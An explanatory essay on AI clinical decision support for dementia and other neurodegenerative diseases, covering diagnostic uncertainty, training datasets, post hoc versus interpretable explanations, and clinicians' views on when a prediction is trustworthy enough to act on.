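# When an AI explanation is good enough to act on: clinical decision support for dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases

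## Diagnosing neurodegenerative disease with AI support, and what an explanation is

Neurodegenerative diseases gradually destroy nerve cells, usually while misfolded proteins build up in the brain. Many of them lead to dementia, a decline in thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause, accounting for 60–80% of dementia cases according to *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026). This systematic review covers 278 studies of machine-learning models that estimate whether someone has Alzheimer's disease or will develop it. The models use data such as cognitive test scores, brain scans, speech or EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken at the scalp).

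Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision. A diagnostic model becomes CDS once a doctor sees its output while deciding about a patient. The output often includes an explanation, which is information about why the model made its prediction. To judge whether an explanation is good enough to act on, one needs to know something about how doctors diagnose neurodegenerative diseases without AI, how often they are wrong, and what happens to the patient when they are.

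### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Doctors begin by taking a history from the patient and usually also from a relative or other care partner, since the symptoms can stop the patient from giving a full account. Cognitive tests follow, such as the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination, then an MRI or CT scan and laboratory tests for other conditions that may contribute. Under the Alzheimer's Association's *New Clinical Practice Guideline on the Process for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), clinicians finish by stating three things: the person's overall level of impairment, their pattern of symptoms, and which brain disease or diseases probably cause it. An AI tool can address any one of these, but evidence that establishes one may not help much with another. For example, a low memory score is good evidence that someone is impaired but weak evidence about which disease is responsible.

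Alzheimer's disease typically starts with memory loss, and MRI often shows shrinkage of the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on. More direct evidence comes from the two proteins that define the disease, amyloid and tau. Positron emission tomography (PET) can show deposits of either in the living brain, and laboratories can measure both in spinal fluid and, more recently, in blood. *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* (Kobayashi, Hirata and colleagues, 2026) traces how these tests changed the definition. In 1984, doctors diagnosed the disease entirely from symptoms and by ruling out other causes. Under the 2024 criteria, a single abnormal core marker (an amyloid PET scan, certain spinal-fluid ratios or a validated blood test) is enough for a diagnosis, whether or not the person has symptoms.

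Diagnosis of the other diseases still depends much more on the doctor's examination. Lewy body disease is named after clumps of a different protein, alpha-synuclein. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* (Goodheart, Brazier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a clinician can call it probable when dementia comes with at least two of four features: parkinsonism (slowness, stiffness, tremor), acting out dreams during sleep, visual hallucinations, and marked swings in alertness. Parkinson's disease involves the same protein but begins with movement problems. When the examination leaves doubt, a SPECT scan, which uses a radioactive tracer, can show whether dopamine-producing nerve endings have been lost. Frontotemporal dementia usually first appears as changes in personality, behaviour or language, with shrinkage or low metabolism in the frontal and temporal lobes.

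Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia: cognition has measurably declined, but the person remains largely independent in daily life. Menezes and colleagues report that roughly 5–10% of people with MCI caused by Alzheimer's disease progress to dementia each year. Many people with MCI have no Alzheimer's pathology. Clinicians define the category for practical purposes by setting a cutoff on test scores that vary continuously, so two people on either side of it may hardly differ.

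Blood tests are moving into ordinary care the fastest. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Elecsys pTau217, from Roche and Eli Lilly, for people aged 55 and over with cognitive decline. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) counts this as the fourth such clearance. Roche says doctors should not use the test alone, according to The Straits Times' *Roche, Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's blood test gets US FDA clearance*.

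How often a test's positive results are correct depends partly on how common the condition is among the patients tested. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For specialist clinics, Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup*, used a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity for a triage test, whose positive results still need confirmation by PET or spinal fluid testing. A test that replaces PET or spinal fluid testing has to reach 90% on both. If, for illustration, 60% of patients in a memory clinic have amyloid, 84% of the positive results from a test that just meets the triage minimum are correct. In a general practice where 15% have amyloid, only 39% are. *Translating blood-based biomarkers into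 Alzheimer’s disease clinical practice* makes the same point about real clinics, and it also applies to the output of an AI model.

### Why the label is uncertain

Only an autopsy shows the full extent and mixture of proteins in a brain. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared German hospitals' diagnoses of 455 people against what neuropathologists found after death.

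| Disease at autopsy | Sensitivity of the clinical diagnosis | Specificity | Share of clinical diagnoses that autopsy confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 77.3% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Lewy body disease, including Parkinson's | 77.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Frontotemporal | 53.2% | 95.3% | 56.8% |

These figures overstate doctors' accuracy in one way, because a patient with several work-ups counted as correctly diagnosed if any of them was right. But the deaths run only to 2017, before biomarkers were widely used, and diagnosis with biomarkers is probably more accurate now. *Cerebrospinal Fluid Classical Biomarker Levels in Mixed vs. Pure A+T+ (A+T1+) Alzheimer's* cites estimates of errors in both directions: about 30% of people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease have a different disorder at autopsy, and 39% of those with some other diagnosis turn out to have Alzheimer's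 disease, alone or alongside something else.

People with dementia commonly have more than one disease affecting the brain. *The pathophysiology of mixed Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia* describes an autopsy series in which 38% of older people with dementia had both Alzheimer's disease and damage to the brain's blood vessels. Goodheart and colleagues note that at least half of people with Lewy body dementia also have Alzheimer's changes. Biomarkers reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. A positive amyloid test shows that amyloid is present, but it doesn't show how much of the patient's impairment the amyloid causes. If a model must output a single disease name for a patient with mixed disease, no available answer is fully correct.

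### What a wrong answer costs

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain in early Alzheimer's disease. Both can cause brain swelling and bleeding. Doctors check for these with repeated MRI scans, but some patients have died from them. Prescribers confirm amyloid before treatment because someone without it would run these risks with no benefit, so a false positive from an MRI model should lead only to an extra test and some worry. Patients lose that protection if the tool is meant to replace the confirmatory test. The test also does little to protect a patient who has amyloid but whose symptoms come mainly from another disease, because the result will still be positive. Mistaking Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's is dangerous for a different reason, which is that people with Lewy body disease can react severely to the antipsychotics doctors sometimes prescribe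 for agitation in dementia.

The anti-amyloid drugs work better when given early, but patients studied by Vöglein and colleagues waited an average of 4.5 years between first symptom and correct diagnosis. How much treatment a patient loses through a missed diagnosis depends on the country. *Blood biomarkers to improve dementia diagnostic accuracy* reports that draft guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence rejected public funding for both drugs in England and Wales. Even where no drug is available, a late diagnosis gives people less time to make their own plans while they still can.

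A person who is wrongly told that Alzheimer's disease is coming may also leave a job or give up driving. People with MCI are generally more aware of their situation than people with dementia, and they often have no family member with them when they hear the news, according to *Biomarker-based diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease* (2014). Doctors have had little guidance on how to break such news. *Addressing ethical challenges of disclosure in dementia prediction* (2020) found no specific US guidelines on disclosing even an established dementia diagnosis.

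### The tools and the data behind them

Most published models are built to identify a person's current condition, and many do the easiest version of this task, which is distinguishing people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy volunteers. Median accuracy for that distinction is about 93.5% in Menezes and colleagues' review, but few doctors need help making it. Predicting decline is harder and more valuable. In predicting which people with MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia, median accuracy was 86.0% for models that combine several types of data and 80.9% for models that use one.

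Other tools attempt differential diagnosis, choosing among several possible diseases. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* (Grammenos, Vrahatis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 model, built on data from more than 51,000 people, that separated ten types of dementia with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing.) The most limited tools take measurements from a scan, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

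Scan measurement also has the longest history in hospitals, which could buy MRI volume software well before 2025. The other kinds of AI support have made little progress. In January 2026, Grammenos and colleagues wrote that AI linking several biomarkers to patients' outcomes was still in early research and absent from routine dementia care. Menezes and colleagues found that only about 4% of studies had tested their model on a genuinely independent group of patients, which matters because models tend to perform worse in a new place. In *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to differences in scanners, protocols, patient populations and diagnostic criteria, and to tests that a clinic doesn't have.

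Much of this work relies on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a multi-site study that follows volunteers over time with scans, spinal-fluid tests, genetics and cognitive tests. ADNI supplied data to 160 of the 278 studies, and nearly half of the 278 used no other data. Its volunteers are typically highly educated and mostly of European ancestry, and many have mainly memory symptoms. ADNI also selected them by strict criteria, so its data largely lack the mixture of illnesses seen in an ordinary memory clinic.

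The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools standardised records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. Fewer than five of the 278 studies used its data, but it covers more diseases than ADNI and links many records to an autopsy. Goodheart and colleagues used NACC data that included 8,188 autopsy-linked records, and they too report limited racial, ethnic and educational diversity.

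The labels in both datasets are clinical diagnoses, which are uncertain. Of 91 ADNI participants diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia who were autopsied, 72 had enough Alzheimer's change to explain their dementia and 19 did not, according to *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*. In NACC, the recorded cause is the one the clinician presumed, and the method used to reach it depends on each centre's routine, as *Association of Alzheimer’s and Lewy body disease pathology with basal forebrain volume* explains.

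Goodheart and colleagues show how wrong that presumption can be. Among 1,020 NACC participants with Lewy bodies throughout the cortex, only 41% had received any Lewy body diagnosis in life, and 47% had an Alzheimer's label with no mention of Lewy bodies. The Munich figure of 77% is much higher, probably because it includes Parkinson's disease, which is easier to recognise. Women made up 46% of the missed cases and 23% of the correctly diagnosed ones. A model trained on such labels will tend to repeat the error, and to do so more often in women. When it does, its explanation might truthfully point to memory loss, and a neurologist might well accept it.

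### What counts as an explanation

Some explanations concern one prediction and others describe the whole model, and the two are easily confused. Delayed recall of a story may be the input that matters most to a model across a thousand patients, but it may have little effect on the prediction for a patient whose recall is normal and who sees people who aren't there. That patient's doctor needs an explanation of that prediction. Someone deciding whether a hospital should buy the tool also needs a description of the whole model.

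Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that its working is the explanation. With a points score, for example, the doctor can add up the points and see how the total arose. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, and that method can describe the model inaccurately. Most post hoc methods produce attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input, or each part of an image, contributed to the prediction. SHAP values do this for inputs such as test scores, and heatmaps do it by colouring regions of a scan. Menezes and colleagues found 24 studies that made explainability an explicit theme, all from 2021 or later, and nearly all of them relied on post hoc methods.

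Four properties help in judging any of these explanations, though papers use the terms loosely. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input differs in ways that should not matter, such as between two scans of a patient on the same day. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with expert judgement or established knowledge of the disease. Usefulness is whether showing the explanation improves the user's performance at the task.

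Suppose a tool estimates the chance of dementia from age, a few test scores and the memory item of the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician's interview-based rating of severity. It lists the CDR memory rating as the main reason for a high estimate. This explanation is stable, because it stays the same when a year is added to the patient's age, and it has fidelity, because the estimate falls sharply when the rating is removed. Any neurologist would find it plausible. But the neurologist using the tool gave that rating herself an hour earlier, and the clinicians whose diagnoses trained the model probably had similar ratings in front of them. The explanation only repeats her own judgement, so it doesn't help her if that judgement was wrong.

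An MRI tool can fail in a different way. Its heatmap may consistently highlight the hippocampus, where a radiologist would look, while the model actually responds to motion blur, which is more common in scans of people with dementia because they find it harder to lie still. This blur is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. The heatmap is stable and plausible but has no fidelity, and it may well persuade the radiologist to trust a prediction based on blur.

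## Whether a diagnostic model needs an explanation: the safety arguments

Hospitals and regulators could require an explanation with every diagnostic model, require only proof that the model is accurate, or insist on models simple enough to read directly. Each policy has defenders who say it protects patients best. Their arguments depend on factual assumptions, several of which hold for only some dementia tools.

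### Why explanations might make diagnosis safer

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core values of medicine. One of their arguments is that explanations should prevent some misdiagnoses. Even a well-validated model will be wrong about some patients. If the doctor can see which inputs produced a prediction, and can recognise when those inputs are poor evidence about her patient, she can overrule the model when it is wrong.

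How much an explanation improves safety depends on whether the doctor can use it to recognise wrong predictions. For example, a man who left school at twelve might take a memory test in his second language. The model predicts Alzheimer's disease, and the explanation lists his low verbal recall as the main reason. His doctor knows why the score is low and discounts it. The error is systematic, because the man differs from the people in the training data in a way that shifts the prediction. The model might also wrongly predict Alzheimer's disease in a woman whose hippocampus has always been small. The explanation would list her small hippocampus, as it would for someone with the disease, so her doctor would have no reason to suspect an error. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations mostly help with systematic errors and that random errors are much harder to spot.

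Doctors will also sometimes overrule a model that is right. Suppose a model is right about 86 of every 100 patients, the median accuracy Menezes and colleagues found for predicting decline from several types of data. If explanations lead doctors to reverse half of the 14 wrong predictions and a tenth of the 86 right ones, doctors will correct 7 errors and introduce about 9. For explanations to reduce errors overall, doctors must be more than six times as likely to reverse a wrong prediction as a right one.

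Explanations may be more useful before a tool is used on patients. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well at the hospital that supplied its data, and an explanation can expose the shortcut by listing it among the inputs that mattered. Amann and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model from Mount Sinai hospital that performed much worse elsewhere because it was responding to traces of the machine the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. In that case, testing the model elsewhere was enough to reveal that something was wrong.

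Explanations are more valuable against a shortcut that is present at every site, such as motion blur. A model that relies on blur could pass tests at several new sites and still misdiagnose a healthy person who fidgets during the scan. Developers would probably notice the problem only if they examined what the model uses. This is a reason to give explanations to developers and reviewers, but it doesn't require showing them to the doctor in the clinic.

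Explanations might also protect a patient's right to disagree. A patient can dispute a diagnosis only if she knows what it is based on, and her doctor can't tell her that if the model is opaque. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that a lack of choice is what threatens a patient's autonomy, so doctors need to explain what each option would mean for her, not the algorithm. That is a good answer for treatment decisions but a weaker one for diagnosis. The patient may know something relevant, such as that she took the memory test without her hearing aids, but she will only think to mention it if she knows the test affected the diagnosis.

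A list of the inputs, with the estimate that a different score would have produced, would be enough for this. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) oppose mandatory explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, but they recommend letting users vary the inputs and see what happens. They also want full transparency when predictions are used to ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines, because fairness then requires clear rules set in advance. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that fair allocation of medical resources demands explainability. This argument would apply to a dementia tool if a clinic used its scores to allocate scarce places for lecanemab treatment.

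Finally, someone has to answer for the diagnosis. A doctor normally does so by giving reasons, but she has few to give if she followed a model she can't interpret. Amann and colleagues add that doctors might follow an opaque model defensively, to avoid blame for departing from it. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, though many don't fully understand how the scanners work.

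A diagnostic model is more like a blood test with a fixed cutoff than a scanner, because a scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, while the model supplies the interpretation. Doctors justify acting on a blood test by pointing to how well it performs and why it suited the patient, and they could justify acting on a model in the same way if they had that evidence. Babic and colleagues point out that post hoc explanations may even hinder an inquiry into a mistake, since they only approximate what the model did. Good records would probably help investigators more. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* likewise defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model.

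### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. *Putting explainable AI in context* presents the philosopher Alex John London's argument that, because doctors often don't know the causes behind what they do, careful testing matters more than explanation. On this view, a well-tested model should be acceptable without an explanation. Insisting on an explanation could also do harm, because a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models for lacking one will misdiagnose more people. Plausible theories have also misled doctors before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed this to be false.

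Amann and colleagues reply that medicine's reliance on unexplained treatments does not excuse doing without an explanation when one is available. This reply is weak if the available explanation is unreliable. A better reply is that most dementia models lack the evidence London's argument requires. His argument might justify using a thoroughly tested tool without an explanation, but researchers have tested few dementia models on independent groups of patients. Even a good result usually means agreement with clinical diagnoses that may be wrong.

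A model can also accurately predict something other than what clinicians need to know. In work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a neural network that predicted death from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. People with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using the model to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous, and testing it on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. A dementia model trained on clinicians' labels carries a similar risk, because it can learn to mislabel Lewy body disease as Alzheimer's, as clinicians often do. An explanation could alert a reviewer to the problem if it showed that the model gave almost no weight to hallucinations.

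Durán and Jongsma base the appeal to accuracy on a philosophical view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability includes checks against known answers, analysis of whether a result is an artefact of the model's design, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They also object that the program producing an explanation is itself opaque, so a doctor who trusts the explanation is still relying on a process they can't follow.

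That objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's view. If testing can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. For example, one could remove the inputs the method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency among the things that make an algorithm reliable.

A more serious difficulty is that a doctor has to decide about one patient using a measure of how the algorithm performs across many. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, notes that the theory allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. The theory therefore can't help the doctor work out whether the algorithm is wrong about this patient.

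Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Two doctors may both believe a warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, and both may put safety first. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliability compelling but remain worried, and this gap between believing and acting is among the first reasons they discuss. An explanation could sometimes help close the gap. If two neurologists accept an estimated 70% probability of Alzheimer's disease and learn that it rests mainly on one poor test score, repeating the test is an obvious next step for both.

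### How an explanation can mislead

Critics mainly object to post hoc explanations of single predictions. Babic and colleagues describe the usual method as fitting a second, simpler function to the black box's outputs and presenting that function as the explanation. The fit is never perfect, so the stated reasons will be wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which ones. People also tend to build a story around whatever reasons they get. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", in which users feel they understand the model better but don't. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also concludes that current methods are unlikely to deliver their promised benefits in decisions about individual patients, and recommends rigorous validation instead.

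*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows how an explanation can match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model made them. Its example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, which the first model never used. Similarly, an explanation in a memory clinic might attribute a prediction to a patient's age when the model based it on brain shrinkage.

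Heatmaps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not how. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A doctor who sees a heatmap for "Alzheimer's disease" could therefore compare it with the one for "healthy". If both highlight the hippocampus in the same way, they give her no reason to prefer either label.

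Rudin argues that every post hoc explanation must be partly wrong, because a perfect one would be identical to the model and could replace it. This is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not of a narrower statement such as "the estimate would fall from 80% to 35% if the memory score were normal", which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again with a normal score.

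How often explanations mislead doctors in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have begun running trials with clinicians. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations can increase trust, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Much of the dispute covered in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* is about whether doctors and patients will trust AI without explanations. Experts agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* that more trust is an improvement only if the predictions deserve it. An explanation that makes correct and incorrect predictions equally convincing would fail that standard. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) is more guarded than the 2020 paper with the same lead author, and warns that an explanation may hide a wrong prediction.

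### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. If post hoc explanations are unreliable and an interpretable model would be just as accurate, there is little reason to accept a black box. The main dispute is whether an interpretable model would be as accurate.

For data that come as a table of meaningful measurements, Rudin says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could correct. In criminal justice, three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score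 that needs more than 130 factors. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, most COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

Others think that interpretability usually involves a trade-off. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* states that high-performing models are typically less transparent, and Amann and colleagues say that traditional interpretable methods perform worse than neural networks in many uses. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, London adds that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do as well as complex ones on a few patient records, but not on images or genetic sequences. Rudin's position is similar. She agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models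 without losing accuracy.

For dementia, then, a black box is hard to justify in a tool that uses age, cognitive test scores and a blood test, but may be justified in one that works from raw MRI, speech or EEG. Developers can also combine a black box with an interpretable model. For example, a neural network can measure the volume of the hippocampus and outline it on the scan for a radiologist to check, and a points score can combine that volume with the other findings.

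Developers can settle the accuracy question for a particular tool by training both kinds of model on the same data and testing them on the same new patients. If the interpretable model is 2 percentage points less accurate, it will make 2 more mistakes per 100 patients before a doctor intervenes. Doctors may be able to make up the difference because they can see what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which would be obvious from a transparent score. Similarly, a neurologist who sees that a points score has no item for hallucinations will know to consider them herself. Interpretability doesn't improve the inputs, though. A score that gives most of its points for the CDR memory rating still repeats a judgement the neurologist has already made.

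### A hybrid proposal for dementia care

A doctor who accepts a 70% likelihood of Alzheimer's disease still has to decide whether to start a drug or order a PET scan. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither a probability nor a list of influential inputs helps enough with that decision. It proposes a hybrid system in which a machine-learning model estimates the probability from symptoms, cognitive tests, scans and laboratory results. A set of expert rules containing diagnostic criteria and treatment guidelines then uses the estimate and its main predictors to generate a short report.

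The report in the worked example says that the patient probably has Alzheimer's disease and lists two key factors, a raised p-tau217 and APOE4, a gene variant that increases risk. Past head injuries make chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a disease linked to repeated blows to the head, another possibility, according to the report. It recommends an amyloid PET scan and, if that is positive, a cholinesterase inhibitor, a drug that can ease symptoms.

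Kang and colleagues take encouragement from PEIRS, an older system in which pathologists maintained about 950 rules that added comments to laboratory reports. They acknowledge that the rules and the model may conflict, and that such systems have succeeded only in narrow fields because experts have to write and update every rule. They suggest testing a hybrid system by giving clinicians its reports in complex cases and measuring the clinicians' decisions.

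The criticism of post hoc explanations also applies to this proposal. The rules make the advice traceable, but if the underlying model is a black box, its "main predictors" come from a post hoc method and may be wrong. A report that reads like a specialist's letter could make those predictors more persuasive. In the worked example, the recommendation to confirm with PET protects the patient more than the stated reasons do. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) raises the broader question of whether, and how far, explainability is worth pursuing.

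### What is different about cognitive disease

It may take years to find out whether a model's dementia predictions are right. If, say, 10% of a clinic's patients with mild cognitive impairment develop dementia within a year, a useless tool that called everyone stable would be right about 90% of them at the end of that year. Hospitals therefore can't count on outcomes to expose a bad tool quickly. This strengthens the argument for checking what a model relies on before deployment and weakens the argument for trusting a model on its record, because that record takes so long to build.

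Slow feedback also makes it harder to catch errors by reading explanations. A neurologist who overrules a model because its reasons look wrong may never learn whether she was right, so she has little chance to improve. Amyloid tests shorten the wait, but only for finding out whether amyloid is present.

Patients with memory loss may be less able to challenge a result, because they may forget the explanation or fail to notice that it relies on a mistake. This makes an explanation written for the patient a weak safeguard, but it strengthens the argument for making results contestable, because the doctor or a care partner must be able to challenge them on the patient's behalf. A daughter might know that her father has never been able to draw, which would explain a poor score on a copying task. People with MCI can more often speak for themselves, and a written explanation to take home would help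 those who come to the appointment alone.

Decisions about dementia are seldom urgent. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors rarely have time to work out why they disagree with a model, but a memory clinic can usually arrange a second appointment. The extra time strengthens the arguments that depend on a doctor reading the explanation carefully. It also strengthens the case for doing without an explanation, because there is time for a confirmatory test. A test such as an amyloid PET scan provides new evidence about the patient, whereas an explanation only provides evidence about the model. Explanations therefore matter least when the tool's output leads to a good confirmatory test. They matter more when the clinic has no access to such a test or when none exists, as when a model predicts whether someone with MCI will decline within three years.

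### Four jobs for an explanation

Some of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the explanation is clear. Babic and colleagues, for example, accept that post hoc explanations can help researchers improve a system, but oppose making them a condition of approval. Proponents describe four different uses for explanations, and each use needs its own evidence.

| Job | Who uses the explanation | What it must do | Evidence that it works |
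|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers and reviewers | Reveal what the model relies on across many patients | It exposes shortcuts that testers have deliberately put into the training data |
| Catching errors in individual cases | The doctor | Help her tell wrong predictions from right ones | Doctors who see it make more correct final decisions than doctors who see only the prediction |
| Communication | The doctor, patient and care partner | Convey what the result rests on and how uncertain it is | Patients or care partners can say what the result means and can point out a mistaken input |
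| Accountability | Investigators, hospitals and courts | Allow them to reconstruct a past decision | An investigator can reproduce the prediction from stored records and establish what the doctor saw |

An explanation method's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. A method that is wrong for one patient in ten may still help developers debug a model, because they look for patterns across hundreds of patients. A doctor relying on the same method sees one explanation at a time and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

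## What clinicians ask for before they act on a prediction

Researchers have asked clinicians what they would need to know before acting on a model's prediction, mostly in intensive care, where staff already work with alarms and risk scores, and less often in memory clinics. The answers are a good guide to what a tool should display, but weaker evidence about what would improve decisions, because people can want information that doesn't help them.

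### What intensive-care staff want

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm. For each of two patients, the prototype showed two lists of the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, each produced by a different post hoc method. The lists differed, and for one patient, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top while the second left it out.

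Twelve of the 14 participants said their trust depended on whether the tool's output matched their own understanding of what was wrong with the patient and why. Three warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information without context could make a clinician less certain. Ten wanted trends in measurements such as blood pressure and had less use for facts such as length of stay, since staff already know that patients who stay longer face more complications.

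Six participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient and the decision are. A nurse contrasted a simple decision, assigning a bed, with a complex one, telling pneumonia apart from chronic lung disease. Working out why someone's memory is failing is also a complex decision.

Only two participants said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Rahman and colleagues think junior clinicians need them more because they are still learning to reason about patients, while senior ones mainly want an explanation when the output surprises them. But junior doctors are probably the least able to notice that an explanation is wrong, so developers who give them more detailed explanations should test those explanations on them.

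Clinicians in the studies reviewed by *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* thought explanations were particularly important when AI disagreed with them. Some doubted that explanations should be required, since nobody asks them to explain their own diagnoses.

The disagreement between the two methods didn't bother Rahman and colleagues' participants much, provided the prediction was right. Six of them trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse would take any alarm seriously, even one with a poor explanation, and then investigate. This is sensible in intensive care, where staff can check a patient within minutes, but checking takes much longer in a memory clinic.

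The researchers also chose only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a wrong prediction.

### How this differs from earlier findings

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked each to imagine a surprising output, such as a cardiac arrest alarm for a patient who had caused no concern. The clinicians wanted to know which inputs drove the result, what information the model lacked and how certain its prediction was. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. They also wanted explanations to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

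The clinicians thought seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but it didn't appeal to them in an emergency. They also pointed out that patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so a tool has to define similarity carefully.

Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed testing any explanation for consistency. Under this test, an explanation should change when the prediction changes, but not merely because developers made a different design choice. Rahman and colleagues' participants were more tolerant of inconsistency, but that is a poor reason to drop the test, because if two methods give different reasons for one prediction, at least one may be misleading, even if the prediction is correct.

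The 2026 study also suggests that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and that staff rely on them less once they have seen the tool perform well. Neurologists using a tool that predicts dementia would gain that experience slowly, so they may depend on its explanations for much longer than intensive-care staff.

### Where developers and clinicians disagree

Developers often have a different idea from clinicians of what an explanation is for. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a tool in a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich for a year. The tool predicts whether someone who has had a brain bleed will lose blood supply to part of the brain within 48 hours. The researchers surveyed 95 clinicians, held a focus group and did 11 interviews. Only four developers took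 part, so the findings about developers reflect one team's thinking.

The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so they displayed attributions based on Shapley values, including a chart of how each laboratory result affected the predicted risk over time. One senior doctor found the factors recorded at admission sensible but had no use for the chart. The doctor wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense. If the risk had peaked on a certain day, the doctor wanted to know what the team had done that day and whether the patient had developed the complication.

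The two groups also trusted different evidence. The developers thought data was the most reliable basis for a decision. The clinicians gave more weight to what they found at the bedside, such as an arm that no longer moved, and one wanted to enter these findings into the tool. The developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, while the clinicians trusted it when it relied on established ones. One doctor saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the predicted risk and wondered whether this was a random correlation. The suspicion was reasonable, since the developers had trained the model on only 143 patients.

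When clinicians judge explanations by whether they match existing knowledge, an accurate explanation that reveals something new will look like a mistake. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared, because clinicians didn't trust them before then. A dementia tool would have little value if its predictions had to be delayed until memory loss was obvious.

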